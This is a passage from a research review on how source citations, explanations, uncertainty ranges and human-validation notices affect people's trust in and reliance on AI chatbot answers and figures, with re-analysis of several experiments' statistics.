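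The researchers suggest that a citation may not influence readers who don't respect its source, or that citations can't shift strongly held opinions. The second explanation fits the earlier experiments in *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), where people using conversational search sought out information that agreed with them more than people using ordinary web search did. Adding references did little to reduce this. Neither explanation applies well to figures such as a drug dose, where most readers have no opinion to defend.

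### Live chats with working sources

He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, tested what happens when people can inspect the sources, which is impossible with screenshots. They asked 394 Americans to chat with an AI search tool and write a short essay about universal healthcare, regulation of social media or gene editing in humans. One group saw no sources. The other four groups saw the title, website and an excerpt of each source, each in a different layout: a list that opened with a click, cards that appeared when the mouse moved over a citation, a list at the foot of each answer, or a sidebar next to the text.

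None of the four groups differed significantly from the group without sources in how credible they found the AI. The published estimates are easy to misread, however, because He and Liu let the effect of each layout vary with the number of citations shown. The main estimate for a layout is therefore its effect with no citations, which is an unrealistic case. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) describes a second experiment with the same AI model, in which participants saw about 26 citations each. The table gives the main estimates and the effects they imply at 26 citations.

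| Layout | Effect on credibility at zero citations | Change per citation | Effect at 26 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| List that opens with a click | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Cards on hovering | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.23 |
| List at the foot | −0.70 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Sidebar | −1.44 | 0.07 | 0.38 |

The effects are in log-odds. An effect of 0 leaves the odds of a higher credibility rating unchanged, and an effect of 0.38 multiplies them by about 1.5. At 26 citations, the large negative numbers for the two most visible layouts disappear, and all four effects are slightly positive. But with about 80 people in each group, the margin of error on each effect is probably more than 0.5 either way, and rounding in the published figures adds as much as 0.13. The results are compatible with a small gain, no gain or a small loss.

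He and Liu also report that the two most visible layouts reduced how much people felt they had learned, but this too is an estimate for zero citations. By the same calculation, the effect at 26 citations is close to zero for both layouts.

He and Liu also adjusted their results for how often participants hovered over and clicked on sources, which people who weren't shown sources couldn't do. If looking at sources changes credibility, the adjustment removes some of the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

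### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Form of the sources | Answers per person | Subject | Effect of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Numerals that showed an address on hovering | 10 | Participants' own questions | +0.41 on a ten-point scale |
| Li and Aral | Clickable references | 9 | Mostly public policy | +0.09 on a seven-point scale |
| Warren and colleagues | Icons in a screenshot | 1 | Plant care, physics, a drug dose | About +0.13 on a five-point scale (estimated), not significant after correction |
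| *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* | Citations in a screenshot | 6 | Divisive political topics | Not significant |
| He and Liu | Four working layouts | One chat, rated at the end | Public policy | Not significant |

Much of the apparent conflict between these experiments may come from their limited precision. A true effect with a d of about 0.1 would be significant in some of them and not in others, and no result in the table rules it out. Other differences between the experiments may still matter, because an average effect of 0.1 could combine a larger effect in some settings with none in others.

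**Working links.** Two of the three null results come from experiments that used screenshots, while both positive results come from interfaces with working citations. Working links seem unlikely to explain the difference, because few participants in the positive experiments inspected the citations, and He and Liu's sources worked but had no significant effect. None of these experiments tested this directly by showing some people an answer with a working link and others the same answer with an icon they couldn't click.

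Being able to compare answers with and without sources doesn't explain the mixed results either. Warren and colleagues' participants saw only one answer, so they couldn't make that comparison, but neither could participants in the two positive experiments, who each saw citations on every answer or on none. The 66 people who rated political answers saw both kinds, and citations made no significant difference to their ratings. Rating more answers does make the averages more precise, which helps the experiments with nine or ten answers detect small effects.

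High starting trust doesn't seem to explain why sources changed little or nothing in some experiments. Citations have little room to raise ratings that are already high, yet Ding and colleagues' experiment had both the highest starting ratings and the largest gain. Without citations, their participants gave an average rating of 7.73, about three-quarters of the way up the scale. Warren and colleagues' participants started about two-thirds of the way up for perceived accuracy, and the political answers that challenged people's views started at 4.6 out of 7 for performance. This is only a rough check because the scales measure slightly different things.

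A health experiment shows how easily people miss a line of text. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 German adults a short text about diets, supplements or snacks. For half of them, a note directly below the text said that ChatGPT had written it. The note names the text's author rather than the evidence behind it, so it isn't a source citation. It made no significant difference to trustworthiness, interest or willingness to act on the advice, and only 41.5% of the people shown the note later recalled that the text had named a source.

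The result for trustworthiness is slightly fragile. The analysis left out 54 people who said at the end that the researchers should not use their data. With them included, the note did have a significant effect on trustworthiness.

If people miss source icons as often as they missed this note, the average effect will be much smaller than the effect on people who notice. A d of 0.2 among the 41.5% who notice would average about 0.08 across all participants, the size of Li and Aral's effect. Warren and colleagues made people look at the screenshot for 30 seconds but do not report whether they noticed the icons.

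He and Liu's experiments come closest to testing this explanation. In the first, people with the sidebar or the list at the foot moved the mouse over a source card about 25 times on average. Some of that was probably accidental, but they are unlikely to have missed the sources altogether. In the second, 372 participants watched a video explaining how to use the sources and then had to cite at least four of them in an essay. Participants with the sidebar hovered over source cards about six times as often as those with the list that opened with a click, yet the layout had no significant effect on trust, confidence or perceived transparency. All the participants had sources, so the experiment can't show whether sources raised trust, but it suggests that making them more conspicuous adds little once people know they are there.

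A familiar source name might affect trust more than the presence of a citation. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a study in which participants scanned citations for outlets such as CNN or the *New York Times*, often without clicking. One of the study's researchers said that some participants trusted an AI answer citing CNN because they already trusted CNN. On divisive topics, judging answers by the outlets they cite could also lower trust, because conservatives and liberals trust different outlets. None of the five experiments in the table varied the reputation of the sources, so this explanation is untested.

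**Opposite reactions that cancel out.** Sources could raise some people's trust and lower others', leaving the average unchanged. *PaperTrail* suggests a similar explanation for why its detailed display of evidence lowered trust (d = 0.44, 26 participants) without changing reliance. Some users may have valued being able to verify claims, while others found errors they would otherwise have missed. If ordinary citations had such opposite effects, ratings would probably vary more with citations than without. In Ding and colleagues' data they varied slightly less, though this may only be because ratings near the top of a scale have less room to vary.

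The explanation with the most support is **the subject of the answer**. Four of the six topics in the study of political answers (healthcare, gun laws, immigration and the environment) closely match topics in Li and Aral's experiment, where references also did not significantly raise trust on any of the four. Universal healthcare was also one of He and Liu's three topics. By contrast, Ding and colleagues let people ask whatever they liked, and the estimated gain in Warren and colleagues' experiment comes from three practical or factual questions.

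Łajewska and Balog's participants said much the same in their comments. One wrote that "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". But the researchers deliberately chose mostly factual questions for the comparisons that involved sources, so they did not test factual questions against subjective ones.

Only Li and Aral tested whether the effect of sources varied between topics, and they found that it did. The variation didn't follow a clear split between fact and opinion, since the gain was significant for police oversight, a political question, but not for adult vaccines, a largely factual one. None of these experiments randomly assigned sources to both kinds of question and compared the gains, so they didn't test the reasonable expectation that sources matter more for a dose or an unemployment rate than for an opinion on gun laws.

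## Experiments on whether sources help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones

The experiments described so far mostly measured ratings. To measure reliance, researchers show participants AI answers that the researchers already know to be right or wrong, record each participant's final answer, and calculate how often participants accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The more the first rate exceeds the second, the better calibrated the participants' reliance is.

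*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments on AI errors by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. People can doubt an answer without checking it, and can check it without changing their minds, so a result for one may not hold for the others. Several recent experiments compare ways of showing sources or evidence. Kim and colleagues ran the main one that counted how many answers people accepted with and without sources.

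### Right and wrong answers with and without sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an August 2024 experiment with 308 American adults recruited through Prolific. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose answers the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but the researchers didn't tell participants how often Theta was right. Answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither, and each participant saw each of these four versions once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

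| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and this difference in effect was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Without explanations, sources barely changed the overall acceptance rate (72.7% without sources, 70.8% with them), so that rate alone would not have shown the improvement.

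The evidence that sources help people reject wrong answers is stronger than the evidence that they help people accept right ones. Averaged over answers with and without explanations, sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 13). They raised acceptance of right answers by about 4 points (interval about −1 to 9). Kim and colleagues conclude that sources increase reliance on right answers. That may be true, but the interval includes zero, so the increase could be due to chance.

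Ordinary chatbots usually explain their answers, so the last two rows of the table are the more realistic comparison. In those rows, sources reduced overreliance by 5.9 points, though the interval just includes zero. The effect did not differ significantly between answers with and without explanations, so it may not be smaller with an explanation.

This is the best evidence that sources improve calibration, but the improvement was modest even though all the sources were real and relevant and most of the information in them was accurate. Nobody has shown that broken or irrelevant links would help similarly. Invalid links had a small effect in Li and Aral's experiment, which suggests that many people would not notice them.

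The choice of questions probably also affected the result. Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The wrong answers to these questions sounded more plausible than the right ones, which explains why participants without sources accepted them more often. Sources can help more than usual when they contradict a common misconception, so the gain may be smaller on questions that people are more likely to guess correctly.

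It also means that the acceptance rate for wrong answers overstates how much participants overrelied on Theta. They accepted over two-thirds of the wrong answers even with sources, but many would have given the same wrong answer without Theta. Participants answered only once, after seeing Theta's answer, so the experiment can't separate the people Theta misled from those who already agreed with it.

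### Quantities in the questions

At least six of Kim and colleagues' twelve questions involved a quantity, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the researchers did not report separate results for these questions. Participants also had only two answers to choose from, so anyone who rejected the wrong one gave the right one. Someone who rejects a chatbot's figure for a drug dose still has to find the correct dose.

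Three of the wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them, and two of these contradictions were numerical. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Another included the claim that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but it listed 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

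Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose own explanations contradicted them, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The inconsistencies occurred naturally in three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. Checking a figure against a linked page takes more effort than comparing two figures in the same paragraph, so people may miss contradictions between an answer and its source even more often.

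In a smaller study for the same paper, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted its figure at first but noticed the mistake after checking sources. The sources helped because ChatGPT's error was in a fact rather than in the arithmetic. Across the study, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases.

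### Seeing a source and reading it

In the main experiment, participants opened at least one source for 318 (26%) of the 1,232 answers that included sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they saw sources but did not open them, and 19.5% if they were shown no sources.

Participants chose whether to click on the sources, so the results don't show that seeing sources adds about 5 points and reading them another 13. Those who clicked may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with, and might have rejected more wrong answers even without sources. *When Should I Trust This?* still draws a similar conclusion in its summary of the experiment: "verifying the sources increased people's performance".

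The table shows three sets of assumptions that fit the results equally well. The second and third columns show how often participants would have been right about Theta's wrong answers if there had been no sources.

| Assumption | Those who clicked, without sources | Those who did not, without sources | Effect of seeing sources | Extra effect of reading them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups were equally good to begin with | 19.5% | 19.5% | 4.7 points | 12.8 points |
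| Reading adds nothing | 29.1% | 16.3% | 7.9 points | 0 points |
| Seeing sources without reading does nothing | 5.4% | 24.2% | 0 points | 31.6 points |

The third row is hard to believe, because it would mean that without sources, the people who clicked would have done far worse than everyone else. The second row is more plausible, since careful people might well do 13 points better than careless ones. Seeing the sources therefore probably helped somewhat, but it is unclear how much reading them added.

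People can learn something from a source without opening it. Theta wrongly answered that the human eye does not have more than a million moving parts, but the web address of one of its sources contained the words "over 2 million working parts", which gave anyone who read it a reason to doubt the answer.

Kim and colleagues suggest that sources may have encouraged slower, more careful thinking. There is little evidence of this in the timings for people who didn't click on a source. They spent an average of 1.08 minutes on an answer with sources, compared with about 1.02 minutes for answers without sources. People who clicked spent an average of 2.11 minutes, but that includes the time it took to open and read the pages.

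Researchers could measure the effect of reading sources by randomly assigning some participants to open them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. They did not randomly assign anyone to open the sources, but they made reading much easier by putting two evidence documents for each claim in the same window. Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none.

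Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. This 38-point gap is much larger than the 3- and 5-point gaps with sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But the claims were different, and participants who doubted a verdict could choose to "do more research" instead of committing to the opposite answer. The experiment also had no group without evidence, so it isn't clear how much of the gap came from reading the evidence.

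Even with the evidence one click away, people who trusted the AI less reported using the evidence more (r = −0.29, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". This fits the idea that doubt leads to checking, which could also explain why people who checked citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment gave lower ratings.

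The researchers randomly assigned explanations, which made participants less likely to open all the evidence. Participants opened all of it 83% of the time without an explanation and 55% to 57% of the time with one. A chatbot that explains its figures at length may therefore make people less likely to check them.

In *Show me the evidence*, the researchers hid the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics in the documents as a sign that the evidence was credible. A figure might therefore make a weak source more convincing, even though the figure is what needs checking.

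### Full articles, passages and explanations

What people read when they check an answer also matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people from Prolific to check details that an AI tool had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the extracted answer, and a third group saw an explanation by a language model.

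The researchers excluded people who repeatedly failed to open this supporting information, so the experiment shows how well people judge answers once they look at it, not whether displaying it helps.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
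| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Trust in the AI tool, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The two calculated rows follow from the others. Suppose people accept a share R of the right answers and a share W of the wrong ones. If 30% of answers are wrong:

all answers accepted = 0.7R + 0.3W

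correct judgements = 0.7R + 0.3(1 − W)

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives:

W = 0.5 + (all answers accepted − correct judgements) / 0.6

For the explanation group, this is 0.5 + (0.865 − 0.808) / 0.6, or about 0.60.

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy (p = 0.08), but the people who read explanations accepted two to three times as many wrong answers as the others. They made up for most of this by accepting nearly every right answer. Overall accuracy would be even more misleading with a more accurate tool. If only 10% of the details were wrong and acceptance rates stayed the same, the explanation group would still accept most of the errors, yet it would be right 92% of the time, compared with 89% for the group with full articles and 84% for the group with passages.

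Showing people passages instead of the full article seems to be a good compromise. People judged answers faster with passages and accepted no more wrong answers. But they rejected more right ones, perhaps because the passages sometimes lacked the information needed to confirm them.

The result for explanations is partly due to how the researchers produced them. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they instructed the model that wrote the explanations to justify the answer. Sometimes it explained why the answer was wrong anyway. A model asked to look for errors would probably have exposed more of them, so the 60% figure should not be read as the usual effect of AI explanations.

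The five kinds of detail were the study's location, the technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. None was purely numerical, though some main findings contained numbers. For example, one right answer was that feeding predators elsewhere had cut predation on nests from 53% to 22% and increased the number of chicks per hen by 130%. The wrong version was a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. The two versions differed in what was measured as well as in the figures, so people could spot the error without comparing numbers.

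The type of supporting material made no significant difference to people's accuracy on the short answers about location and technology. On longer answers, which included the main findings, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with an explanation. It is unclear which result applies better to figures, because a single figure is short, but checking its year, unit and population can require as much context as checking a longer answer.

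Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested citations that show the steps used to calculate a number instead of linking to a web page. Ninety people rated ten statements about online shopping data, four of them wrong. One wrong statement was that 45% of visits by people aged 45 to 70 came from email, when 45% was the share for all ages.

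People rated the wrong statements as less accurate when they had these citations than when they had program code or no explanation. However, the interface highlighted the wrong figures in red, so the experiment shows that people respond to a warning about a number, but not that they find the mistake themselves by reading how the AI calculated it.

### Lower trust, same behaviour

In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who trusted the AI tool more also accepted more of its answers (r = 0.57). But trust can change without a change in behaviour, as the *PaperTrail* experiment showed. Its participants, all NASA researchers, edited two AI-written drafts about missions to Mars, one with ordinary citations and one with the detailed evidence. Average trust in the AI was lower with detailed evidence (3.68 out of 7) than with ordinary citations (4.22), but reliance did not differ significantly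 (0.75 and 0.73, p = 0.313).

Reliance here means how much of the AI's draft participants left alone. The researchers ignored common words such as "the", counted how many of the remaining words participants had added, removed or replaced, and calculated:

reliance = 1 − (number of word changes / number of words in the longer version)

A score of 1 means that the participant changed nothing. The score barely reflects whether participants corrected wrong figures. Correcting one number in a 300-word draft would lower it by less than 0.01, while rewriting the prose and leaving the wrong number in place could lower it a lot. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the detailed evidence helped participants find mistakes.

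The null result for reliance is also imprecise. With 26 people and scores that varied this much, the margin of error is probably about 0.1 either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest change in editing.

Participants' comments suggest that lower trust might not have led to more editing because time pressure left them little choice but to rely on the system. The guideline was about 20 minutes per task, and the system took around 90 seconds to produce a new answer. More than half the participants mentioned time constraints. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

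In one experiment, more detailed evidence raised trust. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, gave 26 creative professionals an AI tool that underlined quotations in green, yellow or red according to how well they matched the source. On the trust scale also used in *PaperTrail*, ratings averaged 5.11 out of 7 with the colours and 4.58 without them, a significant difference.

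The two interfaces may have had opposite effects on trust because they showed users different evidence about the AI's reliability. About 94% of the quotations in Xu and colleagues' experiment were strong matches, so users mostly saw green. In *PaperTrail*, red cards showed users which relevant claims the AI had left out. Users could reasonably trust an AI more after seeing mostly strong matches and less after seeing omissions. But neither experiment measured how many right and wrong statements participants accepted, so neither shows whether the change in trust improved their decisions.

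Xu and colleagues also found that participants hovered over citations six times as often with the coloured underlines. Nearly all of this hovering was over the underlines, which the ordinary version did not have. The number of times participants opened source documents did not differ significantly (an average of 2.6 with the underlines and 1.8 without), so hovering is a poor measure of how much people read.

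Ratings and behaviour can move in opposite directions. When Theta's answer was wrong and had no explanation, sources raised participants' rating of how well the answer was justified from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, and their confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43. Yet the share of these wrong answers that participants accepted fell by 10 percentage points. Neither rating measures trust, but researchers who had recorded only these ratings could easily have concluded that sources made people more vulnerable to errors.

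Overreliance might therefore have risen, fallen or stayed the same in the studies where Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral found small gains in trust, and also in the studies that detected no effect on ratings.

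## Studies of numbers: estimates, statistics and charts

Most of the experiments so far used prose answers. Warren and colleagues included some figures, as did Irons and colleagues, but neither team reported separately how sources affected judgements of them. Other researchers have studied how people respond to estimates, official statistics and charts, though they mostly changed something other than the source. None of the experiments below gave people the same number with and without a source citation while keeping everything else the same.

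### Weight of advice

Researchers calculate weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards an advised number, as follows:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has moved 50 of the 100 units towards the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means they kept their first answer, and 1 means they adopted the advice. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) uses this form of the formula to compare advice from people and from AI.

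The weight can also be above 1 or below 0. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the Wharton business school, gives the example of a user who puts the chance of an event at 25%, sees an AI prediction of 50% and then raises the estimate to 75%. That user's weight of advice is 50/25, or 2. A user who instead lowers the estimate to 20% has a weight of −0.2.

The formula divides by zero when a person's first answer equals the advice, and tiny changes produce huge weights when the two are very close. Researchers often drop these cases, so the measure leaves out many people who already agreed with the AI.

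An average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice, or that half the people adopted it and half ignored it. The average also doesn't show whether the advice helped. If the true answer in the first example was 120, moving from 100 to 150 increased the error from 20 to 30.

### Apartment prices and second dates

Before chatbots became common, researchers often asked whether people rely more on a statistical model when they can see how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment, such as its floor area.

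The third experiment measured weight of advice, which is how far people move their estimates toward the advice they receive. Participants estimated the prices of 12 apartments, then saw a model's predictions and revised their estimates. Those who saw the simple model's formula did not give the predictions significantly more weight than those who used the complex model without seeing its formula (p = 0.205). Yet people probably understood the simple, visible model better, since participants in the first two experiments were better at guessing what it would predict.

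Seeing the formula sometimes made errors harder to catch. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who didn't. In the fourth, a message pointing out the unusual layout helped people correct the price, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. A table of source data beside a figure might have a similar effect, though a single link adds much less to read than a formula.

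*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021), the study that Knowledge at Wharton describes, compared explanations with feedback. In two experiments, with 800 and 711 participants, people estimated the chance that a couple who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They then saw an AI prediction and could revise their estimate. Some also saw a chart explaining the prediction, some learned after each answer what had happened, and some got both.

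The table shows how much each addition raised weight of advice, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. The estimates are the midpoints of the published intervals.

| Addition | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on what happened | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) |
| Chart of what mattered to the model overall | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) | 0.09 (−0.08 to 0.26) |
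| Chart of what mattered for this couple | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) |

Ahn and colleagues conclude that explanations did not robustly raise trust. That fairly describes the results taken separately, but all four estimates for explanations are positive and about as large as the gains from citations in earlier experiments. Pooling the two experiments gives an effect of about 0.12 for the first kind of chart and 0.14 for the second, with intervals that just exclude zero. The effect is uncertain, since it also depended on which close cases the researchers dropped, but a small gain is at least as plausible as none.

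Feedback made people's reactions more extreme. The share of answers that went beyond the AI's number rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. This helps explain why feedback raised weight of advice in both experiments but significantly improved people's predictions only in the first.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a later study of chatbots, found that people struggle to recognise a bad adviser without feedback. Participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the AI 67% of the time if it was always right and 21% of the time if it was always wrong. Without feedback, they followed it 38% and 48% of the time, respectively.

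Feedback appropriately raised reliance on a fairly accurate model in the dating experiments and lowered reliance on a useless one here. A source could have some of the same effect if it shows the reader the correct figure. Jones and colleagues did not test this, because they told participants not to consult outside sources and asked questions with two possible answers rather than a range of numbers.

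Lower trust can also be a sign that people understand a model better. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested charts that explain biased models to people without expertise. When the researchers redesigned the charts to make them easier to understand, people noticed more bias and trusted the models less.

### Ranges and warnings around official statistics

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, studied published figures rather than predictions. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

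The range did not significantly reduce trust in the number (d = 0.17), but the sentence reduced it considerably (d = 0.75). The researchers repeated the comparison in three more experiments, and the range did not significantly reduce trust in any of the four. When they combined all four, the range had a small negative effect (d = −0.15, 95% confidence interval −0.24 to −0.05), compared with −0.55 for the sentence.

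The range therefore lowered trust by about as much as citations raised it in Ding and colleagues' experiment. Four separate null results had hidden this drop. It is not necessarily bad, since people who learn that a figure is uncertain have a reason to trust it less.

The researchers also ran an experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. An article reported an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and one version added that the true rate was between 3.7% and 4.1%. Readers of that version saw the figure as slightly more uncertain (d = 0.19) but did not trust it significantly less. This experiment, too, could easily have missed an effect on trust of −0.15.

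van der Bles and colleagues measured trust in the number separately from trust in the people who produced it. Across the four main experiments, ranges had almost no effect on trust in the producers (d = −0.03), and the sentence had a smaller effect than it had on trust in the number (d = −0.21). When a chatbot quotes a statistic, there is a further distinction to make. A reader may trust the statistics office but doubt that the chatbot copied its figure correctly, and a single question about trust would mix the two judgements.

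People with negative views of immigration trusted a migration figure less, but their views did not significantly change how they reacted to the uncertainty. Citations had little effect on answers to divisive political questions in earlier experiments, but this result suggests that presentation can still affect trust in a figure on a divisive topic.

People can also react to a range in opposite ways. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that, in several studies, 25–49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Showing a range may be more likely to reduce trust when the number is a forecast than when it is a published figure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people who saw a range for future Covid-19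 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

None of the comparisons by van der Bles and colleagues tested the effect of naming a source. In the first experiment, for example, every version attributed the figure to an official report. The experiments also don't show whether precision makes a number seem more reliable, because they didn't compare a figure such as 1,484,000 with a rounded one such as 1.5 million.

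### Charts with a named data source

The closest test of a named source comes from research on charts. Burns, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *From Invisible to Visible*, first asked 64 people which of 18 kinds of extra information they would most want with a chart. To judge whether a chart was trustworthy, participants most wanted to know where the data came from.

In a second experiment, 144 people explained and rated charts with and without extra information about the data source and how to read the chart. They rated the charts with this information as more thorough, but about as accurate, clear, complete and relevant as the charts without it. They also interpreted the charts no more accurately when they had the information.

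The experiment detected no effect on perceived accuracy, but it did not test the source separately from the reading instructions. Instructions might make a chart seem more complicated and cancel some of the benefit of naming a source. Or people may want to know the source but, once they see it, find no reason to change their minds.

In *Trustworthy by Design*, McKinley, Pandey and Ottley (2025) asked 40 people to rank charts by trustworthiness and explain their rankings. Many said that a cited data source increased their trust. But the charts differed in topic and design as well as source, and people don't always know what influenced their judgment. McKinley and colleagues also describe earlier research in which people who weren't told where charts came from rated those from news media as more credible than those from scientific or government bodies. Good design may therefore make data seem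 credible without any citation.

The choice of questionnaire can make sources appear to increase trust when they don't. *Vistrust* (2023) measures trust in a chart's data with six statements, including "The data source was clearly displayed". It treats clear display of the source as a possible cause of trust, and measures trust itself with a separate statement. If a researcher averaged all six, adding a source would raise the "trust" score even if it changed nobody's opinion of the data. A 3-point rise in agreement with that statement alone would raise the average by 0.5, over five times the gain that Li and Aral found.

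### Accurate information that misleads

True information can raise trust without justifying it. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people an AI system that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. The system predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. Participants made their own prediction for each of eight candidates.

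One group saw only the candidate's profile, the AI's prediction and basic information about who had built the system. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw those statistics, profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's scores. All the added information was accurate, but none of it revealed how the system worked.

The third group agreed with the AI 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Its average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group with the least information. The middle group's score of 20.1 did not differ significantly from either, so it isn't clear whether accuracy statistics alone raise trust.

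One of those statistics shows how a correct number can make a system look better than it is. The system was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that every candidate would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time. A reader could follow a link to the test results and confirm the 93.7% without learning about the 94.8%.

All three groups saw that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the system, so this study did not test source citations. Its result still makes it more plausible that a link to an accurate but irrelevant page could raise trust in a number, which Li and Aral's experiment did not settle.

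People who know more about statistics might trust algorithms less readily. In *Factors Influencing Trust in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues gave 1,921 people in 20 countries a 14-question statistics test and asked how likely they were to trust or recommend algorithms in 12 situations. Some situations were low-stakes, such as choosing a restaurant, and others high-stakes, such as hiring or medical priority.

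In high-stakes situations, people who did better on the test trusted the algorithms less. The published estimates imply that someone who answered every question correctly would give a trust rating about 0.6 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 5, than someone who answered none correctly. In low-stakes situations, people who did better on the test trusted the algorithms more.

In half of the situations, the description included a sentence that named the algorithm's statistical method and said that it predicted well. This sentence had no significant effect overall, but it seemed to matter to people with good statistical knowledge when the stakes were low. In low-stakes situations, the difference in ratings between the best and worst possible test scores was about 0.6 points with the sentence and 0.25 without it. Since the researchers could not randomly assign statistical knowledge, other differences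 between people may explain these results. The sentence also gave no source that anyone could check.

### Results that people have checked

Another way to support an AI result is to say that a person has checked it. Paraschou, Karamanidis and colleagues (2025), in *Ties of Trust*, tested this with 29 people in Greece, mostly students, who used a tool in which ChatGPT analysed political speeches. Everyone saw two charts of how polarising the speeches were. The researchers told 15 people that humans had validated the second chart, and told the other 14 only that ChatGPT had produced the two charts in different ways.

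| Perceived accuracy, out of 5 | First chart | Second chart |
|---|---|---|
| Told that people had validated the second chart | 2.93 | 3.93 |
| Not told about validation | 2.86 | 3.50 |

The researchers conclude that human involvement significantly increased trust. But ratings also rose by 0.64 points in the group that knew nothing about validation, so most of the one-point rise in the other group probably came from differences between the charts. The two groups' ratings of the second chart differ by 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published intervals, of about −0.02 to 0.88. The validation message may well have increased trust, but the experiment is too small to confirm it.

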